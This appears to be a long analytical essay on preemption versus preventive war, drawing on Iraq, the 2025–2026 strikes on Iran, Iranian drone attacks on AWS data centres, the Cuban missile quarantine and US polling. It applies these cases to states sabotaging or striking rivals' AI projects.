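Lawrence Freedman, a British historian of strategy, put his criticism in the title of a 2003 article, *Prevention, Not Preemption*. He described prevention as cold-blooded, and preemption as a more desperate move in the heat of a crisis. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Myth of Preemption* (2003) likewise held that the administration had mischaracterised its own policy. The US Army's Strategic Studies Institute, introducing a monograph by the strategist Colin Gray, complained that officials and many analysts had confused the uncontroversial idea of preemption with the controversial idea of prevention.

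The Pentagon news article *U.S. National Security Strategy Based on American Values* (Garamone, 2002) blurred the distinction between preemption and prevention by defining preemption as attacking a threat before it materialises, which would cover almost any preventive attack. It then gave Israel's 1967 strike as the classic case, so readers who approved of that strike could easily conclude that they approved of the new policy too.

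A University of Maryland scholar argued in *Historical Trends on Preemption* (2008), written for the Pentagon, that academics who accused Bush of blurring preemption and prevention struggled to separate the two clearly themselves, and that much of the distinction expressed a moral preference. The 1967 war, which may itself have been partly preventive, supports this. But the distinction is still clear in some cases, and it was fairly clear in Iraq.

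### The war in Iraq

PBS's *White House Sends National Security Strategy to Congress* (2002) noted that the new strategy would support a campaign to oust Saddam Hussein. That October, American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and would probably have a nuclear weapon within the decade. But the CIA told the Senate that Saddam was unlikely to attack the United States in the foreseeable future unless he expected an American invasion. Even if the agencies had been right about Iraq's weapons, an attack would not have been imminent.

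"Some have said we must not act until the threat is imminent," Bush told Congress in January 2003. He replied that waiting would mean trusting in Saddam's restraint.

His lawyers did not rely on that argument. As Brian Finucane points out in *An Unserious Justification for an Unnecessary War* (Just Security, 2026), Washington claimed that Iraq had broken the Security Council resolution that set the terms of the 1991 Gulf War ceasefire. Britain made a similar claim. Its attorney general had privately advised that international law recognised no right to preempt an attack that was not imminent.

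The doctrine also failed to persuade several important allies. France and Germany opposed the war, and Turkey's parliament refused to let American troops invade from Turkish territory. Britain, Australia and Poland sent forces. UN inspectors, who had returned to Iraq in November, said they needed months more to finish their work, but the invasion began on 20 March.

American investigators reported in 2004 that Iraq had no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons. It had destroyed its chemical weapons and ended its nuclear programme in 1991, although Saddam hoped to revive his programmes once sanctions ended. He had stayed vague about what he had, partly to frighten Iran. A government could similarly overestimate a rival's AI.

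Opponents of preventive war call Iraq "Exhibit A", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pressure on Pre-emption*, because they think it shows that the policy needs near-perfect intelligence. A supporter could blame the intelligence rather than the doctrine, but the old rule gave some protection against bad intelligence. If Bush had waited for signs that Iraq was about to use weapons of mass destruction, none would have appeared, because Iraq had no such weapons.

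The invasion of Iraq may have frightened other governments into restraint. Libya agreed in December 2003 to give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes, and American intelligence later concluded that Iran had stopped designing a nuclear weapon that autumn. Fear was probably not Libya's only motive, since it had been trying for years to improve relations with the West. North Korea drew the opposite lesson and tested a bomb in 2006. After NATO helped Libyan rebels overthrow Muammar Gaddafi in 2011, North Korean officials cited his fate as a reason never to disarm. Even if the war in Iraq had made American threats more believable, governments now had less reason to believe that complying would keep them safe.

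### The UN panel and later American strategies

UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan set up a panel of former officials to consider the questions that Iraq had raised. Its December 2004 report kept the traditional distinction between preemption and prevention. The panel accepted that preventive force could be justified, but wanted the Security Council to make the decision. It opposed letting a state act alone against a distant danger because "allowing one to so act is to allow all."

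The panel also proposed five questions for the Council: is the threat serious, is stopping it the real purpose, have other measures failed, is the force proportionate, and will acting probably do less harm than waiting? World leaders did not adopt the questions at a summit the following year.

Bush's second national security strategy, in 2006, repeated the commitment to preemption in the same words, as Kissinger observed in *The Rules on Preventive Force*, but caused much less controversy. President Obama's 2010 strategy dropped the doctrine, but his lawyers loosened the definition of imminence for terrorists. A Justice Department paper that leaked in 2013 argued that a senior al-Qaeda leader could pose an imminent threat even without clear evidence of a specific attack in the near future. President Biden's 2022 strategy promised to stop Iran from getting a nuclear weapon by diplomacy if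 possible and by "other means" if not, so American policy still included a threat of preventive force without calling it preemption.

### What Israel and the United States claimed about Iran

Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites, missile bases, commanders and scientists on 13 June 2025. Four days later, Israel's UN ambassador, Danny Danon, and foreign minister, Gideon Sa'ar, justified the attack to the Security Council in *Identical letters dated 17 June 2025 from the Permanent Representative* (Danon and Sa'ar, 2025). They claimed that Iran had accelerated a secret weapons effort, that further missile and proxy attacks were imminent, and that the two countries were already in an armed conflict. They also called the operation "the last window of opportunity" to stop an Iranian bomb, which is close to the standard Michael Schmitt proposed in 2003.

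Only the claim about missile and proxy attacks describes preemption in the traditional sense. Iran had fired hundreds of missiles at Israel in 2024, but the letter gives no details of an Iranian attack that was imminent on 13 June. It mentions a plan to produce 10,000 missiles within three years, which is a reason for prevention. The evidence for a nuclear emergency was also disputed. Rafael Grossi, head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), said on the day of the letter that his inspectors had no proof of a systematic Iranian effort to build a weapon.

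On 22 June American aircraft bombed the nuclear sites at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan. In *Letter dated 27 June 2025 from the Chargé d’affaires a.i* (2025), which the United Nations published, the United States justified the bombing as collective self-defence, meaning that it was helping Israel to defend itself. The letter doesn't contain the words "imminent" or "preemptive". The stated aim was to destroy Iran's capacity to enrich uranium and stop it from "obtaining and using" a nuclear weapon, which Iran did not yet have.

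The two countries attacked again on 28 February 2026 and killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Israel's defence minister called the operation "pre-emptive", according to Al-Monitor's *Global reaction to Israeli, US attacks on Iran* (2026). Israel's letter to the Security Council instead made the classic argument for acting before a shift in power. In the passages quoted by Meletis (2026), in *The attack on Iran at the UN*, Sa'ar argued that Iran's nuclear and missile capabilities would soon reach a stage at which effective defence would "no longer be possible".

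The American letter, which the United Nations published as *Letter dated 10 March 2026 from the Permanent Representative* (2026), called the fighting the latest stage of an "ongoing international armed conflict". In April the State Department's legal adviser, Reed Rubinstein, expanded on this in *Operation Epic Fury and International Law* (2026). He argued that the June 2025 war had never legally ended, and that a state already in a conflict does not have to show before each operation that a new attack is imminent. The United States therefore did "not rely on a theory of imminence". But in a footnote he defended prevention on its merits, writing that the last effective chance to protect civilians from an Iranian nuclear attack would come before Iran had a weapon.

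Finucane, who once helped draft such letters for the American government, thinks this argument confuses two bodies of law. Rules about how to fight apply whenever an armed conflict exists, and capturing a single soldier may be enough to start one. Separate rules govern whether a state may resort to force. Russia and Ukraine had been in an armed conflict since 2014, he notes, but that did not make Russia's 2022 invasion lawful. He adds in Just Security's *On the State Department Memorandum “Operation Epic Fury and International Law”* (2026) that President Trump had himself announced the "Official END" of the 2025 war.

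Bush's strategy stretched the meaning of an imminent threat, while Rubinstein's argument removes the need to show one. A government that could point to earlier hostilities could also use that argument to justify attacking a rival's AI project. The United States and China have spent years breaking into each other's networks, but few lawyers would call that an armed conflict. A cyberattack that killed people might change this, and the country attacked could then describe a strike on a data centre as the next stage of a war already under way.

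### How other governments responded

Iran called the attacks aggression and insisted that the UN Charter allows self-defence only after an armed attack. It also cited the Security Council resolution that condemned Israel's 1981 raid on Osirak, according to The New Region's *Iran urges UN to ‘condemn’ Israeli, US attacks on nuclear sites* (2025). Finucane recalls that when the United States voted for that resolution, its diplomats said a state's capacity to injure or even destroy another could not by itself justify force against it. That principle would count heavily against bombing an AI laboratory.

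In June 2025, several members of the Security Council condemned Israel's attack as a clear violation of the UN Charter, according to Opinio Juris' *Jus ad Bellum Under Strain* (2025). The G7 countries affirmed Israel's right to defend itself. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that Saudi Arabia condemned the Israeli strikes but expressed only "deep concern" about the American ones.

In 2026 China and Russia strongly condemned the attack on Iran, while Australia and Canada supported it, according to All Israel News' *Western nations largely express 'concern' but offer only lukewarm support* (2026). Spain restricted military cooperation with the United States, as Britain did at first. Yet India's World's *A World Divided* notes that most Security Council members did not condemn the initial attack. After Iran retaliated against several Gulf states, the Council condemned Iran's attacks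 in a resolution with 136 co-sponsors, according to Qatar's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Qatar Sends Ninth Identical Letter to UN, UNSC Regarding Iranian Aggression* (2026).

Lawyers were less divided than governments over the 2026 attack. Within days, Just Security reported a broad consensus forming that it went beyond self-defence. Even Schmitt, who had been open to the idea that Israel's June 2025 operation was lawful, did not give this one the same benefit of the doubt.

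The label does not seem to explain these reactions well. Governments' alliances and their opinions of Iran probably mattered more, and the American veto ruled out any resolution against Washington. A state with a veto or powerful allies could therefore attack an AI project and escape formal condemnation, even if few lawyers accepted its reasons.

### What the attacks did to Iran's nuclear programme

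Trump said the June 2025 strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear sites. An early American intelligence assessment reportedly found that they had set Iran's nuclear programme back by only "a month or two", according to Waatea News' *Expert says US was not acting in self-defence* (2025). The CIA's director replied that rebuilding would take years, and in July the Pentagon estimated a delay of up to two years. The estimates probably differ partly because they measured different things. Rebuilding the bombed enrichment plants would take far longer than making a crude weapon from material Iran had already enriched.

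The main uncertainty is Iran's enriched uranium. Before the war, the IAEA calculated that Iran had about 440 kilograms enriched to 60 per cent, enough for roughly ten weapons if enriched further. Iran then suspended cooperation with the agency and kept inspectors out of the bombed sites, so the agency could no longer verify where the uranium was. As in Iraq after 1981, the attack damaged the known facilities but left outsiders knowing less about the rest of the programme.

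The strikes interrupted enrichment. Shortly before the 2026 war, Secretary of State Marco Rubio said Iran was "not enriching right now" but was trying to regain the ability. By the American account, the first attack gained about eight months before a second, much larger one seemed necessary. The second attack's effect is harder to establish. Early in the fighting, the IAEA had "no indication" of damage to nuclear facilities, according to the United Nations, but the bombing continued for weeks afterward. A ceasefire began on 8 April.

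### Whether the Iran policy was preemption

When Hendrycks and Khoja compared MAIM with American action against Iran's nuclear programme, they called that action "preemption". This is the wrong word on the usual definition, because a programme that might produce a bomb is not an attack about to begin, and the United States did not claim otherwise in its letter of June 2025. Israel's claim about imminent missile attacks comes closer to that definition, but Hendrycks and Khoja were writing about nuclear development. Their usage matches the 2002 strategy, in which preemption includes stopping a capability before it exists.

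Calling Israel's attack on Iran "preemption" also leaves out the demands that came first. In the spring of 2025 Trump gave Iran 60 days to reach a nuclear agreement, and after Israel attacked he remarked that it was day 61. Demanding that a state stop an existing programme by a deadline is compellence, and in this case the threat failed and a preventive attack followed.

This makes Iran an awkward precedent for a policy that depends on assurance. Israel attacked in June 2025 while American and Iranian officials were still holding talks. In February 2026 the Omani mediators expected technical discussions to resume the following week. American officials could reply that negotiating is not complying, and that Iran had never agreed to give up enrichment. But according to Rubio, Iran was not enriching when the United States attacked the second time. A Chinese official studying the case might conclude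 that pausing an AI programme during talks with Washington would not protect it.

### Iranian drones and Amazon's data centres

On 1 March 2026, the day after the war began, Iranian drones hit two data centres in the United Arab Emirates belonging to Amazon's cloud computing business, Amazon Web Services (AWS). A nearby drone strike damaged a third in Bahrain. The Uptime Institute considered this the first confirmed military attack on a very large cloud provider, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*. Amazon said in a statement quoted by Fortune (2026) that the strikes damaged the buildings and cut their power, and that water used against the fires did further damage. The strikes disrupted banking, payments, ride sharing and food delivery, according to *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE*.

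About a month later, Iran named Microsoft, Google, Apple, Meta and Nvidia as possible targets in the Gulf. According to Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations*, Iran then threatened but did not strike a $30 billion data centre in the Emirates, part of Stargate, OpenAI's programme of very large computing sites.

These attacks physically resemble the fourth rung of the MAIM ladder, but Iran was attacking what it saw as part of its enemy's war effort, as states have long attacked railways and telephone exchanges. It was not trying to stop anyone from building superintelligence. The United States and Israel were already bombing Iran, which was also firing at airports, ports and residential areas across the Gulf. Iranian state media said the Bahrain site was a target because Amazon supported the American military, according to Torre News'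 *Amazon's Bahrain data center targeted by Iran for support of U.S. military* (2026). The American armed forces did use Amazon's cloud, including to run an unclassified version of Anthropic's Claude. The military connection did not make the strikes lawful, since they harmed civilian services and landed in countries that denied taking part in the war.

The attacks still support the claim by MAIM's proponents that AI infrastructure is easy to disrupt, because cheap drones disabled expensive buildings that nobody had designed to withstand them. But the Gulf sites were within easy reach of Iran, whereas a Chinese strike on Indiana or Texas would need long-range missiles that American commanders might mistake for a nuclear attack. The disruption was also mostly regional, and Amazon helped customers move their work to data centres elsewhere, an approach similar to Mazarr's resilience strategy.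 A frontier project might not recover as quickly, because a training run that needs tens of thousands of linked chips is much harder to move than a bank's records.

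## What the legal label did in the Cuban missile crisis

President Kennedy's government used the word "quarantine" partly to avoid a war, forty years before the Bush administration used "preemption" to justify starting one. On 22 October 1962, eight days after an American spy plane photographed Soviet nuclear missile sites in Cuba, Kennedy announced that the navy would stop ships carrying offensive weapons to the island. He also demanded that the Soviet Union remove the missiles already there.

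Stopping ships on their way to another country is normally a blockade, and lawyers had traditionally treated a blockade as an act of war. The Justice Department's *Authority of the President to Blockade Cuba* quotes an 1883 ruling by a West Virginia court that a lawful blockade is "conclusive evidence" of a war. Some lawyers accepted "pacific" blockades in peacetime, but only against the blockaded country's own ships. The United States planned to stop ships from every country, especially Soviet ones.

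### An air strike or a blockade

Kennedy's advisers spent several days choosing between bombing the missile sites and blockading the island. Leonard Meeker, the State Department's deputy legal adviser, took notes at their 19 October meeting (Teaching American History, *Record of Meeting During the Cuban Missile Crisis*, 1962). McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, wanted an air strike because a blockade would leave the missiles in place. Dean Acheson, a former secretary of state, agreed and thought the United States should have its showdown with Khrushchev quickly.

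General Maxwell Taylor, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, argued the next day that this was the last chance to destroy the missiles, because the Soviets would soon camouflage them. According to the JFK Library's *Minutes of the 505th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1962), Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, replied that an air strike would destroy two-thirds of the missiles at best. McNamara expected the Joint Chiefs' plan of 800 sorties to kill several thousand Russians and lead to an invasion.

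Robert Kennedy, the attorney general and the president's brother, compared a surprise air strike to Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941. According to Meeker's notes, he said that "for 175 years we had not been that kind of country." In his memoir, *Thirteen Days* (Kennedy, 1969), Kennedy recalls passing the president a note that said he now knew how the Japanese leader Tojo had felt when planning Pearl Harbor.

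He was open to prevention, however. That same afternoon, he said it would be better for Americans' children and grandchildren to eliminate the Soviet threat now, since the odds would only get worse. He objected mainly to a surprise attack. He wanted a blockade first, then a warning, and an air strike only if work on the missile sites continued.

On 22 October the president gave his own reasons for rejecting an air strike: it might miss some missiles, would resemble Pearl Harbor, would raise the risk of nuclear war and would probably end in an invasion. The moral comparison with Pearl Harbor was one of several reasons, so he might have rejected the strike without it.

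### Why "quarantine"

Secretary of State Dean Rusk preferred "quarantine" because "blockade" would remind people of the Soviet blockade of Berlin in 1948 and 1949. The State Department's *Minutes of the 506th Meeting of the National Security Council* record that the legal meaning of the two words was "identical". Kennedy accepted Rusk's word, and pointed out that the United States could still impose a total blockade later.

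Meeker later gave a more legal reason, which was to avoid implying a state of war. Some officials had wanted to declare war on Cuba, since a country at war has a recognised right to stop neutral ships. Kennedy refused because he thought a declaration would create pressure to attack the missile sites.

The State Department said publicly that a blockade is meant to crush a country's economy, whereas the quarantine kept out only certain weapons and let food and medicine through. Rusk also argued against stopping fuel at first, because that would blur the difference between removing the missiles and overthrowing Fidel Castro.

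### The case for OAS authority

In August, before anyone had found the missiles, the Justice Department's *Authority Under International Law to Take Action If the Soviet Union Establishes* (1962) concluded that preventive force against missile bases would ordinarily be unlawful without evidence of an imminent attack. The opinion argued, however, that the Monroe Doctrine, the American warning of 1823 against European intervention in the Americas, had created a looser rule of self-defence for the region. Meeker rejected the idea that the doctrine gave the United States special legal rights, and the government did not use it in its legal case.

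In September Abram Chayes, the State Department's legal adviser, had doubted that a blockade would be lawful at all. Colman (2019), in *Towards 'world support' and 'the ultimate judgment of history'*, describes how Chayes put these doubts aside after the discovery of the missiles and became the policy's chief legal advocate. The main alternatives looked like this:

| Legal basis | Attraction | Difficulty |
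|---|---|---|
| Declaration of war | A right to stop neutral ships | Pressure to attack the missile sites |
| Self-defence | No need for anyone's approval | Cuba had attacked nobody, and Moscow could copy the argument |
| UN Security Council | The clearest authority | A certain Soviet veto |
| UN General Assembly | No veto | An uncertain majority |
| Organization of American States (OAS) | Votes that officials expected to win | Possible need for Security Council approval |

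Chayes and Meeker chose the OAS, a regional body that then had 21 members. The Rio Treaty of 1947 let OAS members act together against a danger to peace in the Americas, even without an armed attack. They could use measures including armed force if two-thirds of them, or 14 countries, voted in favour. The UN Charter allows regional organisations to deal with threats to peace, so the lawyers argued that an OAS vote would make the quarantine lawful.

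The weak point was Article 53 of the Charter, which forbids regional "enforcement action" without the Security Council's authorisation. Chayes had mentioned this problem himself in September. The quarantine's defenders later answered that the OAS had only recommended the use of force, which was not enforcement, and that the Council had never rejected the quarantine. Harlan Cleveland, another State Department official, thought this argument gave regional groups far too much freedom, because the Soviet Union could have its Warsaw Pact allies vote for action against an eastern European country that tried to break away.

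Acheson and Nicholas Katzenbach, the deputy attorney general, thought self-defence was enough legal justification. According to the JFK Library's *Minutes of the 507th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1962), Rusk disagreed because claiming self-defence under Article 51 of the Charter might give the Soviet Union a basis for attacking Turkey. The United States had nuclear missiles in Turkey, close to the Soviet border. Chayes later added that a claim of self-defence would have implied that each country could decide for itself when to use force.

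British government lawyers saw a further problem with self-defence, because the quarantine seemed to them "designed to prevent the threat becoming imminent", which would make it preventive. Myres McDougal, an American international lawyer, was more sympathetic, arguing in *Soviet-Cuban Quarantine and Self-Defense* that states had traditionally had a broad right of self-defence, provided that outside observers could judge whether a decision to use force was reasonable.

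### Votes, restraint and a way out

The OAS voted on 23 October that its members should take all measures, "including the use of armed force", to keep more offensive weapons out of Cuba (The Maritime Executive, *Defusing the Cuban Missile Crisis*). Venezuela contributed two destroyers and its only submarine. The historian Renata Keller, writing in the Jamaica Gleaner (2025), sees the vote as support for multilateral action rather than for American power, and says Latin American leaders were also protecting their own countries. American economic aid helped too, and the historian Barton Bernstein, whom Colman cites, calls the method "deft coercion".

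The legal case persuaded fewer people in other allied governments. Harold Macmillan, the British prime minister, asked Kennedy for the best legal case available, but Macmillan's own lawyers were unconvinced. Australian officials worried that the same reasoning would let the Soviet Union blockade Australia if it accepted American missiles. Both governments supported Kennedy anyway because they needed the alliance. The legal argument gave them an answer to critics at home, which was useful in Britain, where a newspaper poll found 36 per cent opposed to the blockade.

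The quarantine also left Moscow a way out, though more because of the action than its name, since a ship can turn around with its cargo intact. Llewellyn Thompson, a former ambassador to Moscow, insisted on delaying enforcement by a day so that the Soviet government could send its captains new orders, and by 24 October ships carrying weapons were turning back. They could have done the same if Kennedy had announced a "blockade", although a declaration of war would have made retreat more humiliating. Khrushchev was not persuaded by the word, and complained that the Americans were violating freedom of navigation.

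The label's clearest effect was to limit how much force the navy used. Because the government had said it was stopping only offensive weapons, the navy had a reason to let other cargo through. It allowed the Soviet tanker *Bucharest* to continue after its crew reported carrying fuel. The Americans detained and inspected only one vessel during the quarantine, the Lebanese-registered *Marucla*.

Yet a mild name can also make force easier to use. A country at war has legal duties towards the neutral ships it stops. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Rx Naval Quarantine* objected that the United States had accepted none of these duties, because it was officially at peace. But the United States claimed much of the power of a country at war, and its government had privately kept open the option of stopping everything.

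### Why the missiles left

Bundy had been right that a blockade alone would not remove the missiles, which stayed in Cuba when the ships turned back. An intelligence note of 25 October, in the State Department's *Cuban Missile Crisis and Aftermath*, described the Soviets as trying to end the quarantine while keeping the missiles there.

Over the next three days the United States prepared visibly for an invasion. On 27 October Kennedy approved the call-up of 24 air reserve squadrons, according to the JFK Library's *Summary Record of the Ninth Meeting of the Executive Committee* (1962). The invasion plan required the call-up, and McNamara thought it would "keep the pressure on the Russians". The Soviet Union had far fewer nuclear weapons than the United States, and its conventional forces could not have defended Cuba against an invasion. Colman writes that historians mostly agree Khrushchev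 gave way because of this weakness and the danger of catastrophic escalation.

Khrushchev also received two concessions in return. Kennedy publicly promised not to invade Cuba and secretly agreed to remove the American missiles from Turkey within six months. McNamara had predicted on 19 October that the United States would have to give up its missiles in Turkey and Italy, so American officials were thinking about this kind of concession before they announced the quarantine.

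Law may still have helped. Keller's *'Responsibility of the Great Ones'* (2019) credits the OAS and the UN with helping to shape the peaceful outcome. U Thant, the acting head of the UN, mediated, although he told Castro that he thought the blockade was illegal. Radhika Withana thinks skilful legal argument contributed to the American victory. Colman doubts this because he thinks the Soviet Union had the better legal case and had to retreat anyway.

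### Whether the law was a pretext

Quincy Wright, a leading American international lawyer, thought the quarantine was clearly illegal (Opinio Juris, *Remembering Abe Chayes on the Cuban Missile Crisis*, 2012). The scholar Jutta Weldes regards the word "quarantine" as camouflage for aggression against a sovereign state. Even inside the government, Richard Gardner, who worked on UN affairs, wrote that a blockade could not be justified "by using some other name".

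The French sociologist Raymond Aron was sceptical in a different way. According to *Raymond Aron's "International Law"*, he thought a realistic international law might let small countries choose socialism, but could not let them acquire missile bases that changed the balance of terror. In his view, the quarantine was legitimate because nuclear weapons had changed world politics, and the OAS vote added little legitimacy.

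Good evidence supports the charge of pretext. When Meeker said a blockade would be legal if the OAS voted for it, Robert Kennedy answered, "That's all political; it's not legal." The president told congressional leaders that he would go ahead with an illegal blockade if the OAS refused. Meeker's defence, *Defensive Quarantine and the Law* (1963), opens with the claim that law cannot be expected to stand still, an argument a lawyer might make when existing law does not support his client.

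But the government also changed its plans to suit the legal case. Officials decided to approach the OAS before the UN, and the president said they had needed firmer evidence of the missiles partly to win the 14 votes. Robert Kennedy told the National Security Council on 22 October that the blockade would be illegal without those votes. The government also gave up the simplest argument, self-defence, because it did not want Moscow to use the same argument. The law had some influence on how Kennedy acted, though probably little on his decision to act.

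### Calling action against an AI project "deterrence" or "enforcement"

Some of the effect of the word "quarantine" in 1962 required no institution, because a government can limit itself by announcing what it will stop and what it will leave alone. The label "deterrence" limits MAIM poorly, since it covers everything from covert sabotage to missile strikes. A promise to interfere only with fully autonomous AI research would be closer to Kennedy's promise to stop only offensive weapons. The attacker could abandon it just as easily, but other governments would at least notice if it went further. If the sabotage were secret, they could not hold the attacker to that limit.

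Giving an action a legal label does not provide a way out if the action itself leaves none. Intercepting AI chips on their way to a rival's project would be the closest equivalent to the quarantine, because the ship could go home with its cargo undamaged. A cyberattack that ruins a training run, by contrast, destroys work that the developers cannot recover. An attacker could still give warning first, as Robert Kennedy wanted to do before any air strike, but that would also give the target time to protect itself.

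Calling an action "enforcement" rather than "deterrence" implies that the target has broken a rule and that somebody has the authority to act. In 1962 the United States could use a fifteen-year-old treaty that set a voting threshold and listed the permitted measures. No such treaty exists for AI. MIRI has drafted one, but no government can cite a draft. If Washington sabotaged a Chinese laboratory and called it enforcement, its allies could not point to a vote that authorized it, and China would not have broken any promise.

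The OAS had suspended Cuba's government, and the Soviet Union was never a member, so the OAS resolution carried weight mainly with countries already friendly to Washington. A vote by an American-led group to disable Chinese AI projects could have the same limit. China could also gather its own partners and hold a vote against American data centres, much as Cleveland feared the Soviet Union would do with the Warsaw Pact.

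## Public and allied support for preventive and preemptive strikes

A government that disabled a rival's AI project would want support from its own voters and allies. During the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy's officials wanted fourteen votes in the Organization of American States before the navy stopped any ships. Polls suggest that most Americans prefer deterrence to preventive war when asked in general terms, but many of the same people accept a preventive attack when the question names a weapon or a country.

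### Silverstone and the norm against preventive war

Scholars used to argue that democracies could not start preventive wars. The political scientist Randall Schweller claimed in 1992 that only non-democratic great powers had waged them, from Sparta's war on Athens to Hitler's invasion of the Soviet Union. He thought voters would refuse to pay for an unprovoked war and would find it immoral to kill people because of a guess about the future.

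Iraq was a hard case for this theory. *Can Democracies Initiate Preventive War?* (Silverstone 2003) notes that 77 per cent of senators and 69 per cent of representatives authorised the war after an open debate. Silverstone found from the transcripts that 22 per cent of senators and 23 per cent of representatives objected on principle to preventive war without an imminent threat. This was the main reason opponents gave, so the norm against preventive war existed, but few people outside the liberal wing of Congress held it. The Senate had been more reluctant in 1991, when it authorised the Gulf War by only 52 votes to 47, even though Iraq had already invaded Kuwait.

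Silverstone's national survey of November 2003, which he describes in *The Ethical Limits to Preventive War* (2005), found a similar pattern among voters. Americans agreed by 76 per cent to 18 that the United States should not attack countries that posed no imminent threat. When asked about a country developing chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, 50 per cent supported force and 43 per cent opposed it. For an Iran suspected of developing nuclear weapons, the split was 47 to 43.

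Those questions differed in several ways, so the jump from 18 to 50 per cent does not measure the effect of any single difference. Some respondents may have assumed that a country with such weapons was an imminent threat. But Silverstone seems right to conclude that there is no general American norm against preventive war. Party and ideology predicted respondents' answers better than anything else he measured.

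### Whether it matters how near the danger is

None of the best-known surveys fully isolates the effect of imminence on support for a strike. A survey that did would keep the enemy and the weapon the same and vary only the expected date of the attack.

Anderson and Reiss (2018), in *Law and Public Intuition on the Use of Force, Part 2*, come closest. They used Google Surveys to reach a weighted sample of 1,000 American internet users. Respondents said which actions by a foreign country would justify American force. The actions ranged from verbally threatening the United States, to improving forces and positioning them for a strike, to attempting a strike. The threat was conventional in some versions and nuclear in others.

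If an enemy attempted a nuclear strike, 42.8 per cent of respondents thought American use of nuclear weapons would be justified, compared with 32 per cent if the attempted strike was conventional. The difference almost disappeared when the enemy made verbal threats or improved its forces, because few respondents thought using nuclear weapons was justified in either case. Support for ordinary military force usually changed by no more than three percentage points when the threat was nuclear. Anderson and Reiss take this as evidence against the idea that people care less about whether an attack is imminent when the weapons are terrible. However, they deliberately excluded attacks meant to destroy another country's nuclear capacity, which are the nearest equivalent to attacks on an AI project.

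Haworth, Sagan and Valentino did ask about such attacks in *What do Americans really think about conflict with nuclear North Korea?* (2019). In February 2019 the polling firm YouGov showed 3,000 Americans a fictional news story in which North Korea had resumed testing long-range missiles and the United States was considering a large air strike. Six groups read versions that differed in the strike's chance of success, the expected deaths and whether the United States would use nuclear weapons. In one version, North Korea had also attacked an American ship and killed 46 sailors.

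Most respondents in every preventive scenario preferred not to strike. By contrast, 52 per cent of those who read about the ship, where the attack had already happened, preferred a massive conventional strike. No respondents read about an imminent attack, so the experiment distinguishes support for retaliation from support for prevention but provides little evidence about preemption.

The strike's chance of success affected support more than the number of enemy dead. Preference for the strike fell from 41 to 23 per cent when its chance of success fell from 90 to 50 per cent. Raising the expected North Korean deaths from a nuclear strike from 15,000 to 1.1 million had no significant effect. The Japan Times (2019) reported this as a third of Americans backing a nuclear strike that would kill a million civilians.

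The researchers also asked whether people would approve if the president ordered the strike anyway. While 33 per cent preferred the nuclear strike with the lower death toll, 50 per cent would have approved of it. A president who had already decided to strike might therefore find much more support than a poll of people's preferences suggests.

In an earlier experiment by Sagan and Valentino, at least 59 per cent of respondents would have approved of a nuclear strike on Iran. Preble (2017), in *How Americans Feel About Going to (Nuclear) War*, treats this as evidence that voters would do little to restrain a president. But in the experiment's scenario the United States was already at war with Iran, so the result concerns support for using nuclear weapons during a war rather than for starting one.

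In *Public Opinion and the Democratic Peace*, Tomz and Weeks (2013) told people in the United States and Britain about an unnamed country that would have a nuclear bomb within six months. They gave everyone the same timing but randomly described the country as a democracy or not. Support for a conventional strike on its nuclear facilities was about 11 points lower in the American sample and about 13 points lower in the British one when the country was a democracy. This was mainly because respondents thought a democracy was less threatening and that attacking it was less moral. They did not expect a strike on a democracy to cost more or be more likely to fail.

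This suggests that people judge a weapons programme partly by who owns it. American voters might see a Chinese superintelligence project as more dangerous than an identical British one. By the same reasoning, a Chinese strike on an American laboratory would probably win little sympathy in Britain, even if the laboratory were close to recursive self-improvement.

Critics think such experiments make voters look more warlike than they are. 38 North's *A US Preventive Strike Against North Korea* (2019) objects that the survey's North Korea scenario included a warning that a strike would become less effective with time, but no reason why Kim Jong Un would launch an attack that would probably destroy him, and too little about diplomacy and deterrence. One respondent who favoured the strike reasoned that without it there was a "100 percent chance of future attack". Duck of Minerva, a political science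 blog, criticised the survey for asking people to support a breach of the UN Charter. *Breaking Bad?*, by Carpenter, Montgomery and Nylen, examines whether surveys of this kind change what respondents think the rules are.

These objections cast more doubt on the exact percentages than on the comparisons between groups, since every group in the survey about North Korea read the same basic story. But they matter for AI, because a pollster would have to explain superintelligence to most respondents before asking about it, and the explanation could easily determine their answers.

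### Pew's question before and after Iraq

Pew Research Center has repeatedly asked Americans whether military force can be justified against countries that may seriously threaten the United States but have not attacked it. *Americans are split on the principle of pre-emptive military force* (2017) reports that support was highest in May 2003, a few weeks after the invasion of Iraq, when 67 per cent said such force was often or sometimes justified. Support had fallen to 60 per cent by 2004, and was 52 per cent in November 2009 and 50 per cent in October 2017.

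The decline fits the disappointment that followed the war, but opinion did not shift at the same pace in both parties. In May 2003, 57 per cent of Democrats and people who leaned towards them thought such force could be justified. By January 2007, 59 per cent thought it could rarely or never be justified. Republican support was still 83 per cent in July 2004 and had fallen to 68 per cent by 2017.

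Pew calls this "pre-emptive" force, but its question does not specify how imminent the threat is. Respondents could be thinking of an army on the border or of a laboratory that might become a threat in ten years. The trend therefore measures how Americans feel about striking first, but not whether they distinguish preemption from prevention.

In the poll that Silverstone cites from before the invasion of Iraq, 66 per cent preferred deterrence and 25 per cent preferred preventive war. Pew Research Center's *Americans Favor Force in Iraq, Somalia, Sudan and……*, published early in 2002, reported that 83 per cent would consider evidence of Iraqi help with the September 11 attacks a very important reason for war. 77 per cent said the same about Iraq developing weapons of mass destruction, so a past attack was only slightly more persuasive than a future danger. Support for force fell from 73 to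 56 per cent when the question mentioned heavy American casualties.

### What Americans thought of the attacks on Iran

In 2012 many Americans seemed willing to attack Iran's nuclear programme. An NBC News/Wall Street Journal poll that March, in a table compiled by the Jewish Journal, found 52 per cent in favour and 40 per cent against. Pew found that 58 per cent thought it was more important to stop Iran from getting a bomb, even by military action, than to avoid a war. The American Conservative's *U.S. Public Support for Attacking Iran Much Weaker Than It Appears* objected that Pew's wording implied that military action would work. The Jewish Journal noted that support was much lower when pollsters offered talks as a third choice.

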